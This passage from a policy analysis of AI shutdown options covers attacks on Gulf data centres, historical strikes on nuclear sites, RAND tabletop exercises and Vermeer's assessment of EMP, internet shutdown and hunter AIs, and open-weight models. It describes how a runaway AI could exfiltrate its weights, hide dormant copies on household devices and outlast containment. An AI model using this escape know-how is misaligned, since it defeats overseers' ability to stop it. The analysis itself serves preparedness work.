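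They also had time to leave. In Bahrain, about 24 days passed between the first damage and 26 March, when MongoDB warned that its customers could no longer modify their databases there. In that time, a system with a copy in one of the undamaged zones could have sent out the 1.05-terabyte weights file from the earlier example nearly 25 times, even at 100 megabits a second.

AWS was urging everyone to move, and its staff were helping them. If a government damaged a data centre without destroying it, the owner and its innocent customers would likewise start copying their software to other countries as fast as they could. A runaway model's weights could easily be copied too, particularly if the owner didn't believe the model was dangerous.

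The Gulf strikes can't show how well a model trying to survive would manage. Amazon's customers had valid accounts, money and other data centres to move to. They were also mostly moving ordinary databases and websites, which need far less hardware than a leading AI model.

### Building continued despite the threats

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the large AI site that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies, as a possible target. In July the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could independently verify the claim (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so customers had no new outage to report. An attacker trying to stop an AI system would have similar trouble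 confirming success, since a data centre that goes offline may have been destroyed, or its owner may have moved the work elsewhere.

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the attacks, although insurance costs have risen sharply and some developers' boards have become more cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the UAE campus, but OpenAI says it is making good progress there. The US also made it easier to build by publishing a rule in July that lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced American chips without an export licence until April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

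The UAE has responded mainly by planning data centres that are harder to destroy. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the country will probably replace most of its planned 5-gigawatt campus with a network of sites, some of them underground, though G42 says work is going to plan. The government has also let some organisations move data abroad, despite its generally strict rules on keeping data in the country. Both steps make sense if the UAE fears another attack, but they would also make a runaway AI there harder to shut down.

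### The Daejeon fire

An accidental fire in one building in South Korea halted hundreds of government computer systems. On 26 September 2025 a lithium battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses many of the government's systems, and the fire burned for nearly 22 hours. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports that officials raised their count of halted systems from 647 to 709. The national system for reporting infectious diseases was among them.

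The fire directly damaged only 96 of these systems, which the government expected to take up to a month to recover (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). After 21 days it had restored 357 of the 709. It gave priority to the most important systems, but nine of the 40 in the top grade were still down, going by the percentages in The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The last systems came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire (The Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*).

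Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the fire destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which the government had not backed up elsewhere because there was too much data. The weights file in the example is about 800 times smaller, so anyone who wants a second copy of a model can keep one cheaply. A fire or a missile is therefore much more likely to destroy a government's archive than the last copy of a finished model.

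The fire also shows why officials would hesitate to destroy a data centre that people depend on. Three weeks later, half of the government's halted systems were still down, even though South Korea wasn't under attack and its government was free to concentrate on recovery. A minister deciding whether to bomb or burn out a comparable building would have to expect at least that much disruption, and the model might already have moved to other computers.

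### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel's government believed Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. But Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, so it would have been difficult to divert enough material for a bomb unnoticed.

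Historians disagree about how long the attack delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Defenders of the attack can point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb ten years later, when it fought the United States and its allies over Kuwait. *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Betts, argued that there was no evidence of a delay and that the attack may have sped up Iraq's efforts. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building nuclear weapons without a firm plan. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a secret programme with much more money and staff.

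The two sides disagree mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor, which nobody can observe. After the attack, Iraq turned from plutonium to enriching uranium, which it could do in buildings that foreigners didn't know about. When the 1991 war began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

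Those inspectors dismantled the programme, which they could do only because Iraq had lost the war. The 1981 attack destroyed one reactor. Whether it also delayed the programme is disputed. If it did, the delay was useful because the war and the inspections came before Iraq had finished a bomb.

### The strikes on Iran, June 2025

Israel began a campaign against Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, attacking facilities and killing scientists. On 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. Within days, officials gave very different estimates of the damage.

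| Source | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked to the press | A delay of a few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Several key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
| The Pentagon's spokesman, in early July | A delay of one to two years |

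Some of these statements are compatible because they are about different things. Iran might need years to rebuild its largest plants but only months to start a few surviving centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in a small building. How soon it could make a bomb also depended on about 440 kilograms of uranium that it had already enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA could no longer say where all of it was. Political pressure probably also explains some of the disagreement, since the US president had already announced complete success.

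Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in early July 2025. In 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, which no inspector had visited since the strikes, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. Without inspections, outsiders couldn't determine how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the first campaign.

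### Where the comparison holds

Nuclear plants and large AI data centres are expensive, hard to hide and slow to build, so a rival can find one and strike before it has served its purpose. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it started operating. Yudkowsky's call for strikes on rogue data centres follows the same logic.

Countries would probably react to attacks on data centres much as they have to attacks on nuclear plants. After such attacks, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret and Iran shut out the inspectors. Within months of the attacks on its data centres, the UAE began planning to spread them out and bury them, even though nobody had accused it of building anything forbidden. A first strike on a data centre may therefore succeed but leave the attacker knowing less about the next one. In the earlier deterrence model, this would reduce *d*, the chance of detecting a project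 in time.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Two extra years could be very valuable if governments negotiated a treaty with inspections or researchers found out how to control the system, but they would matter little if the target rebuilt in secret and everyone else carried on as before. The case for a strike on a training site is strongest when the attacker has a plan for the time it gains, and there was no agreed plan for either Osirak or the 2025 strikes.

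### Where it fails

Unlike nuclear material, a model's weights can be duplicated. Destroying two of three equally sized enrichment plants removes two thirds of the target's capacity, but a target that loses two of three copies of a model's weights can make more the same day. Iran could move its uranium, but it had a fixed amount and inspectors knew roughly how much to look for, whereas nobody can count the copies of a file.

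This makes the attacker's task much harder as the copies multiply. If each attack destroys its copy with probability *p*, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, then:

*chance that no copy survives = pⁿ*

If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each copy of a model, the chance of destroying every copy is 73% for three copies, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. These figures assume that the attacker knows where every copy is. It would be easier to destroy the chips needed to run a very large model, since they are harder to hide than a disk that holds a copy.

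Bombing a data centre would hardly slow the industry as a whole, though, because chips are replaceable and the world is making them quickly. New Carlisle, the largest site on Epoch AI's list, had a little over 3% of world capacity. If that capacity doubles every 10 months, as the computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doing, growth elsewhere would make up for the loss of New Carlisle in about two weeks, and for the loss of the five largest sites in about six. The owner of a destroyed site would wait much longer, and a country that couldn't buy advanced chips might not recover for years.

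The harm to bystanders also differs. Osirak wasn't yet supplying anything that Iraqis relied on. The data centres in Bahrain and Daejeon held the records of banks, companies and government departments with no part in any dispute. Some AI sites only train models, and a government could destroy one of these and cut off fewer users, but the same chips often train models at some times and serve users at others.

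Location may matter most, because the largest AI sites are in the United States, which has nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iraq in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025, partly because neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even when Iran was already at war with the United States, the American-owned buildings it struck were in Bahrain and the UAE. A rival that wanted to hurt an American AI company might also find its foreign sites less dangerous to attack, but those sites do not yet have much AI computing. The first part of Stargate UAE will draw 200 MW, about a fifth of what New Carlisle's computers use.

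## RAND's exercises and options for an AI that has spread worldwide

Bombing or disconnecting one data centre would hardly affect a runaway AI that was already running on computers in dozens of countries. In spring 2025, RAND began asking officials and researchers to advise an imaginary president during such a crisis. In November 2025, one of its scientists published an assessment of three drastic measures that might work worldwide.

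### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in two months with different players each time. A run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics otherwise little changed.

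In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

In the second turn, a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

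| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players took part as current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The players in the third run were almost all analysts, most of them junior. The officials did have relevant experience, as they included former deputy secretaries, military officers and civil servants. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

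Four conversations are a small sample, and RAND chose the players partly for their interest in AI. Its analysts picked out the main themes from written notes and report how many groups raised a point, not how many people agreed with it. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

The script probably limits the findings more than the numbers do. RAND had the agents spread worldwide by the second turn, whatever the players did in the first, so no group could find out whether a quick shutdown would have stopped them. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about and ask for than of what would work.

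### Why the players needed to know who was responsible

All four groups spent the first turn discussing who had carried out the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would stop China from exploiting the confusion elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

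The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess could therefore be worse than a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that mobilising against an innocent China would do three times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one. Mobilising would then be the better choice only if the chance of Chinese guilt was above 75%. If the harms were reversed, any chance above 25% would be enough. Advisers who agreed about the evidence could therefore give the president opposite advice if they disagreed about which error would do more harm.

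Waiting for better evidence was also difficult because players feared further attacks. The less they knew about what might come next, the more they favoured aggressive and disruptive measures to prevent it. In the game, the script supplied the answer after a week. After the Hugging Face attack, when nobody was considering a war, OpenAI needed nine days to trace the attack to its own agents.

The players looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They named three:

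- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

Isolating a suspect data centre makes sense on this list because it would interrupt either a Chinese hacking operation or a rogue AI, and officials could reverse it if they were wrong. They would still need to know which data centres to suspect, and the players noted that the US government has limited ability to monitor an AI system's behaviour and would depend on information from the owners of the affected networks. "No regret" also presumably applies only to isolating a modest number of sites. Officials would regret disconnecting half the country's data centres as a precaution if the attack turned out to have come from somewhere else.

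The need to find out who was behind an attack is also a reason to disconnect a data centre rather than destroy it. Players wanted to capture and study copies of the attacking model to learn who owned it and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Investigators can examine the disks of a disconnected data centre, whereas a missile might destroy evidence the president needs to decide whether to call Beijing for help.

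### Doubts about a wide shutdown

Every group doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of "cyber-physical" systems, meaning computer-controlled machinery such as vehicles, drones and the equipment in power stations and waterworks. The players did not reach a view on whether the government could shut down all its data centres, so their doubts are only indirect evidence about that. But the practical problems they raised are similar to those of shutting down data centres.

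Officials would first need a list of the machines in use. They would then need the companies that make and operate them, including foreign ones, to cooperate at short notice, since many robots are imported. A software command might not stop a machine whose software the attacker had already taken over, so some players suggested building a physical switch into each one. Two groups discussed how such switches could have been introduced before the crisis, and worried about security and civil rights.

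The players thought a shutdown might be necessary and preferred to target the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which those were. To decide what infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't estimate how much their own emergency measures would harm the public.

After the second briefing, many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible because the agents had spread so far. All four groups still wanted to attack the agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to coordinate an attack. All the groups wanted backup systems for services such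 as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China, set up in advance by both governments. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could serve as this if both sides are willing to use it.

At least some players in every run also wanted to develop AI quickly for cyberdefence. That could conflict with isolating or closing data centres, because the defenders' AI would also need chips.

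Players in two of the groups also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with additions such as a quick way to attribute the attack. That could show whether players who knew the culprit from the start would choose sensible measures or argue about something else instead.

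### Vermeer's three options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three of the measures people propose for the second turn's problem: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system. Michael Vermeer, who had earlier helped write the report on the exercises, told Vox that in discussions of rogue AI "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

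He chose them because they could conceivably have a global effect and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and that officials have already established that it poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. His paper therefore leaves out the detection, the attribution and much of the argument that occupied the players. He also considers an exceptionally capable AI, which might control important machinery and keep running without human maintenance.

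Vermeer left out missile strikes on power or computing sites because, after a brief look, he concluded that they would be hard to scale worldwide. He left out cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of a network because he considered them too local. A strike or a power cut might still work against a system at one known site. Where officials can identify specific targets, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. He also suggests that later studies look at strikes on key infrastructure.

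### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Several such explosions could in principle disable the computers, communications and power supplies that an AI depends on. Vermeer argues that this would be viable only if four things were true.

**The pulse might not do enough damage.** At full strength it could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of that strength, and large computing sites may offer similar protection. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off such a weapon.

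The pulse would be more likely to damage power lines than shielded computers. That could cut off the AI's electricity, but the largest data centres have their own generators and most homes do not.

**The United States would need enough suitable weapons.** One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but over most of that area the pulse is weak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three quarters of the maximum strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. For a worldwide attack, he takes a tenth of the Earth's land as an example:

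*150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions*

By the same arithmetic, covering all the land would take 1,500 explosions. Fewer would be needed if an attacker targeted only places with large data centres, or if a weaker pulse were enough. But a system that could also run on scattered ordinary computers might survive in the areas left out. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse. Nobody knows how long the intervals would need to be.

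**The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people.** Survivors would need communications, electricity and computers to deal with whatever remained of the system. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might strengthen its position.

**Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire.** The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, and the launches would look to their governments like the start of a nuclear war. American officials could try to explain beforehand, but Russian or Chinese leaders would have to believe, within minutes, that dozens of American warheads were meant to stop an AI. If there were time to persuade them, there might also be time to arrange a less destructive shutdown together.

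Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the attack had to cover the whole world. The last condition is the hardest to accept, because a mistake about it could kill far more people than the AI had killed.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. It would not switch off existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

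**Routing.** The internet consists of many separate networks that continually exchange information about how to reach different addresses. If the largest network companies all withdrew that information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need nearly simultaneous control of most of those companies, many of them foreign. Other networks would detect the disruption, and their automatic safeguards might reverse it. Vermeer also doubts that a very capable AI would have much trouble setting up new routes through smaller networks.

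**Names.** The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the name system an easier target than routing. But many other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers shut down. In that time, the 10-gigabit connection in the earlier example could send a 1.05-terabyte weights file about 100 times. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, which people depend on much more than software does.

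The third way is to disconnect the internet's **cables and exchange points**. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of them in time would be physically impossible. But traffic is concentrated, and he estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of it. Satellites and private links would still carry data, so the AI's copies could still communicate, but more slowly.

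Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is a little more optimistic. He thinks a partial disconnection could still disrupt the AI, though it would probably keep spreading to some extent. The slower connections would most hinder an AI that had to move very large files or split one model's work between distant buildings, and would have the least effect on copies that could each run alone.

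All three methods would also cut off hospitals, banks, emergency services and the officials trying to manage the crisis. Those officials would still have to find and remove the AI from each affected machine, and organise this work without the internet.

### AI tools sent against the rogue system

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them and the idea is highly speculative. He describes two kinds of tool.

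Vermeer also describes "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing capacity, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to break into systems and change themselves fast enough that the AI couldn't simply delete them. Ideally they would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats that as optional because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

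A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue system and remove it from the machines it had infected. It would need to be very good at hacking and also stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The restrictions that kept it safe could make it too weak to beat an unrestricted opponent. If its makers removed them, it might become a second runaway system.

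The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. A rogue AI might have to rely on hacked devices, whereas governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres. That advantage depends on the data centres and the network staying in operation. Shutting down the largest sites as a precaution might disable a government's best weapon against the rogue AI, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse could destroy it.

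Vermeer recommends layering the three options. In his example, officials would deploy the AI tools first, then restrict the internet to limit further spread, and keep the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order is sensible because it starts with the least destructive measure. But restricting the internet would hinder the AI tools, since a hunter/killer AI can't follow its target across networks that officials have disconnected.

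Gruetzemacher would instead use such tools after other measures had contained the AI, to clear out what remains. The tools can't immediately take away the computers, networks and power that an AI needs, and clearing it out would be easier if it had stopped spreading.

### Between one data centre and the whole world

Vermeer's main conclusion is that existing tools may not be able to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation is essential. His second conclusion is more favourable to shutting down data centres. The three options look drastic partly because he assumes that the United States must act alone and at once. If governments and companies had planned together, he writes, many of them could respond locally at the same time.

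A coordinated shutdown of data centres would be one such response. An agreement with five American companies would cover most of the world's AI chips, though not any copies of the AI that could run on ordinary computers. Shutting down the root servers would require control of 12 organisations in four countries and might not hinder the AI at all.

Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped its operators but hasn't yet set up spare copies elsewhere, and still depends on computers that people can identify. He expects the problem to grow suddenly after that, because a system that has got out of one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three. If he is right, officials would have one good opportunity for a limited shutdown. If they missed it, they would have to choose between much broader measures and leaving the system running.

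Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could bring an AI back even after a successful worldwide shutdown. In his scenario, the AI divides its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. He concedes that this might need excessive computation and run very slowly. The AI would also need to have gained access to all those devices beforehand. The surest remedies he offers are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and networks before reconnecting anything. He doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

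Elsewhere Vermeer is more hopeful about keeping a system from getting this far. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence would remain subject to the limits of physics and computation. Gruetzemacher explains that if engineers base security on limits that no intelligence can get round, the AI has to rely on methods that may fail or give it away, such as persuading a person to help. That is a reason to build such defences into data centres now, but they offer little help once copies are running on computers without them.

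### What RAND recommends, and what governments have done

The UK government commissioned RAND's report on preparing for loss of control, according to a briefing from the House of Lords Library. Somani and colleagues published it in July 2025, with recommendations for governments, AI developers and public safety institutes. The ones that matter most for a shutdown are to:

- agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it
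- share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power
- have developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly
- consider making developers report risks and incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns
- prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible, and research better ones
- protect model weights against theft.

Governments have made the most progress on reporting. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both measures match RAND's recommendations, but legislators were working on them before RAND published, so the recommendations may not have influenced them.

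There has been less progress on defining "loss of control". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term appears in SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US Senate bill. But in May 2026 Gruetzemacher wrote that people still didn't generally agree on what it meant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Such a list could help officials recognise an incident sooner if they also agreed how much of each sign would justify a shutdown.

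Britain has done more on research than on emergency planning. Its AI Security Institute has one team working on ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control and another on making their aims match people's intentions. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The following month another minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a written question how departments were coordinating their preparations for a loss of control. In his answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described the institute's research and up to £27 million in grants, but didn't mention a response plan or say who would be in charge.

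He also said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already warned in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The shutdown powers that members of both Houses proposed in 2026 would have helped to fill that gap.

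RAND has since taken its exercises to Europe, with help from the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. These players were closer to real decision-makers than most of those in Robot Insurgency. Because people controlled the AI in this scenario, the sessions are more informative about making decisions under pressure than about catching a rogue system.

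The officials still had trouble deciding when the attacks had become a national crisis. Without an agreed threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also couldn't reliably check the developer's claims about its model's risks. In the scenario, their own government had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. A real minister with the legal power to order a shutdown might delay it for the same reason.

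Despite its drawbacks, the relationship with the developer gave the officials someone to pressure. They lost that too in the second turn, when a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safety restrictions.

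## Open-weight models and capability that needs few chips

The competitor in RAND's European exercises was fictional, but real companies regularly publish the weights of their models for anyone to download and run. In late 2026 the most capable of these open-weight models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. Copies could then spread around the world without the model having to escape first, as a runaway system would.

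### What it takes to run Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at each step. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has the same figures, so it is a good guide to the hardware K3.1 Pro needs. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), about 1.5 times the size of the weights file in the earlier example, so a transfer would take about 1.5 times as long.

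Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, according to the developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines if it has many users. It also cites a configuration from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, with 64 chips or more. At the small end, the catalogue page for *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible.

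Few households could afford this, but a university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could. MIRI's researchers thought a cluster of 100 H100s might be quite difficult for governments to find, and eight GB300s have less computing power than that.

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3, another leading open-weight model, within a month of its release by the Chinese company Z.ai on 4 September. This figure may overstate how many people can run the model, because one company may download the same files many times and many people who have them lack the chips. But it also leaves out any further copies made from those downloads. Excluding 99% of the downloads would still leave about 4,100.

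### Why nobody can recall it

The Chinese government could order Moonshot to stop serving K3.1 Pro, and Hugging Face could take down the model's page. Neither step would affect people who already had the files. Moonshot's licence lets them use, modify and redistribute the model, although companies that sell access to it and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement.

There is no single host to close down either, because almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model, as Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* points out. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one provider, Umans itself, used the public download to serve K3 on the day the weights came out, with no advance briefing and no commercial tie to Moonshot.

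The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover a firm that runs K3.1 Pro privately on its own machines. The European Commission could have the model withdrawn from the EU market, but the files would stay on European disks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

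Many users want open weights because nobody can withdraw the model or change it without their consent. Hugging Face relied on this in July when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on its servers.

A developer's last chance to limit an open-weight model is therefore before it publishes the weights. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. The company reports that the released version solved 81% of the problems in a difficult cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The precaution lowered the score by only about a tenth, and a user with suitable data could presumably restore some of the missing ability through further training.

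### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. If that lag holds, governments that stopped a dangerous closed model might have only months before anyone could download an equivalent. For each day, Epoch's researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, using a single score that combines many benchmarks. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Their previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

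The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

Cyber abilities matter more than average ability in many scenarios where someone might want a shutdown. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

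The two ends of AISI's range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and they had no defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3.

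American officials sound more reassuring about the same models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

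These findings are compatible. Two closed models made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026, so an open model that matches the best model from February can still be far below the best from June. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the April advances as quickly.

A short lag at release also grows until the next open model appears. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compared open releases since May 2024 with earlier closed models on one fixed index. According to his figures in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most leading open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. At release, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

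Suppose a developer finds that a closed model is dangerous a month after releasing it, and shuts it down the same day. If the cyber lag stays at four to seven months, an open model with similar abilities would arrive three to six months after the shutdown. People would have longer if the developer found the danger in testing before release. They would also have longer if the leading open developers held their models back, but all of those developers would have to agree, and they are in different countries. Moonshot is Chinese, and the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

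An open model can do damage without matching the best closed one. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the same ability needs fewer chips each year

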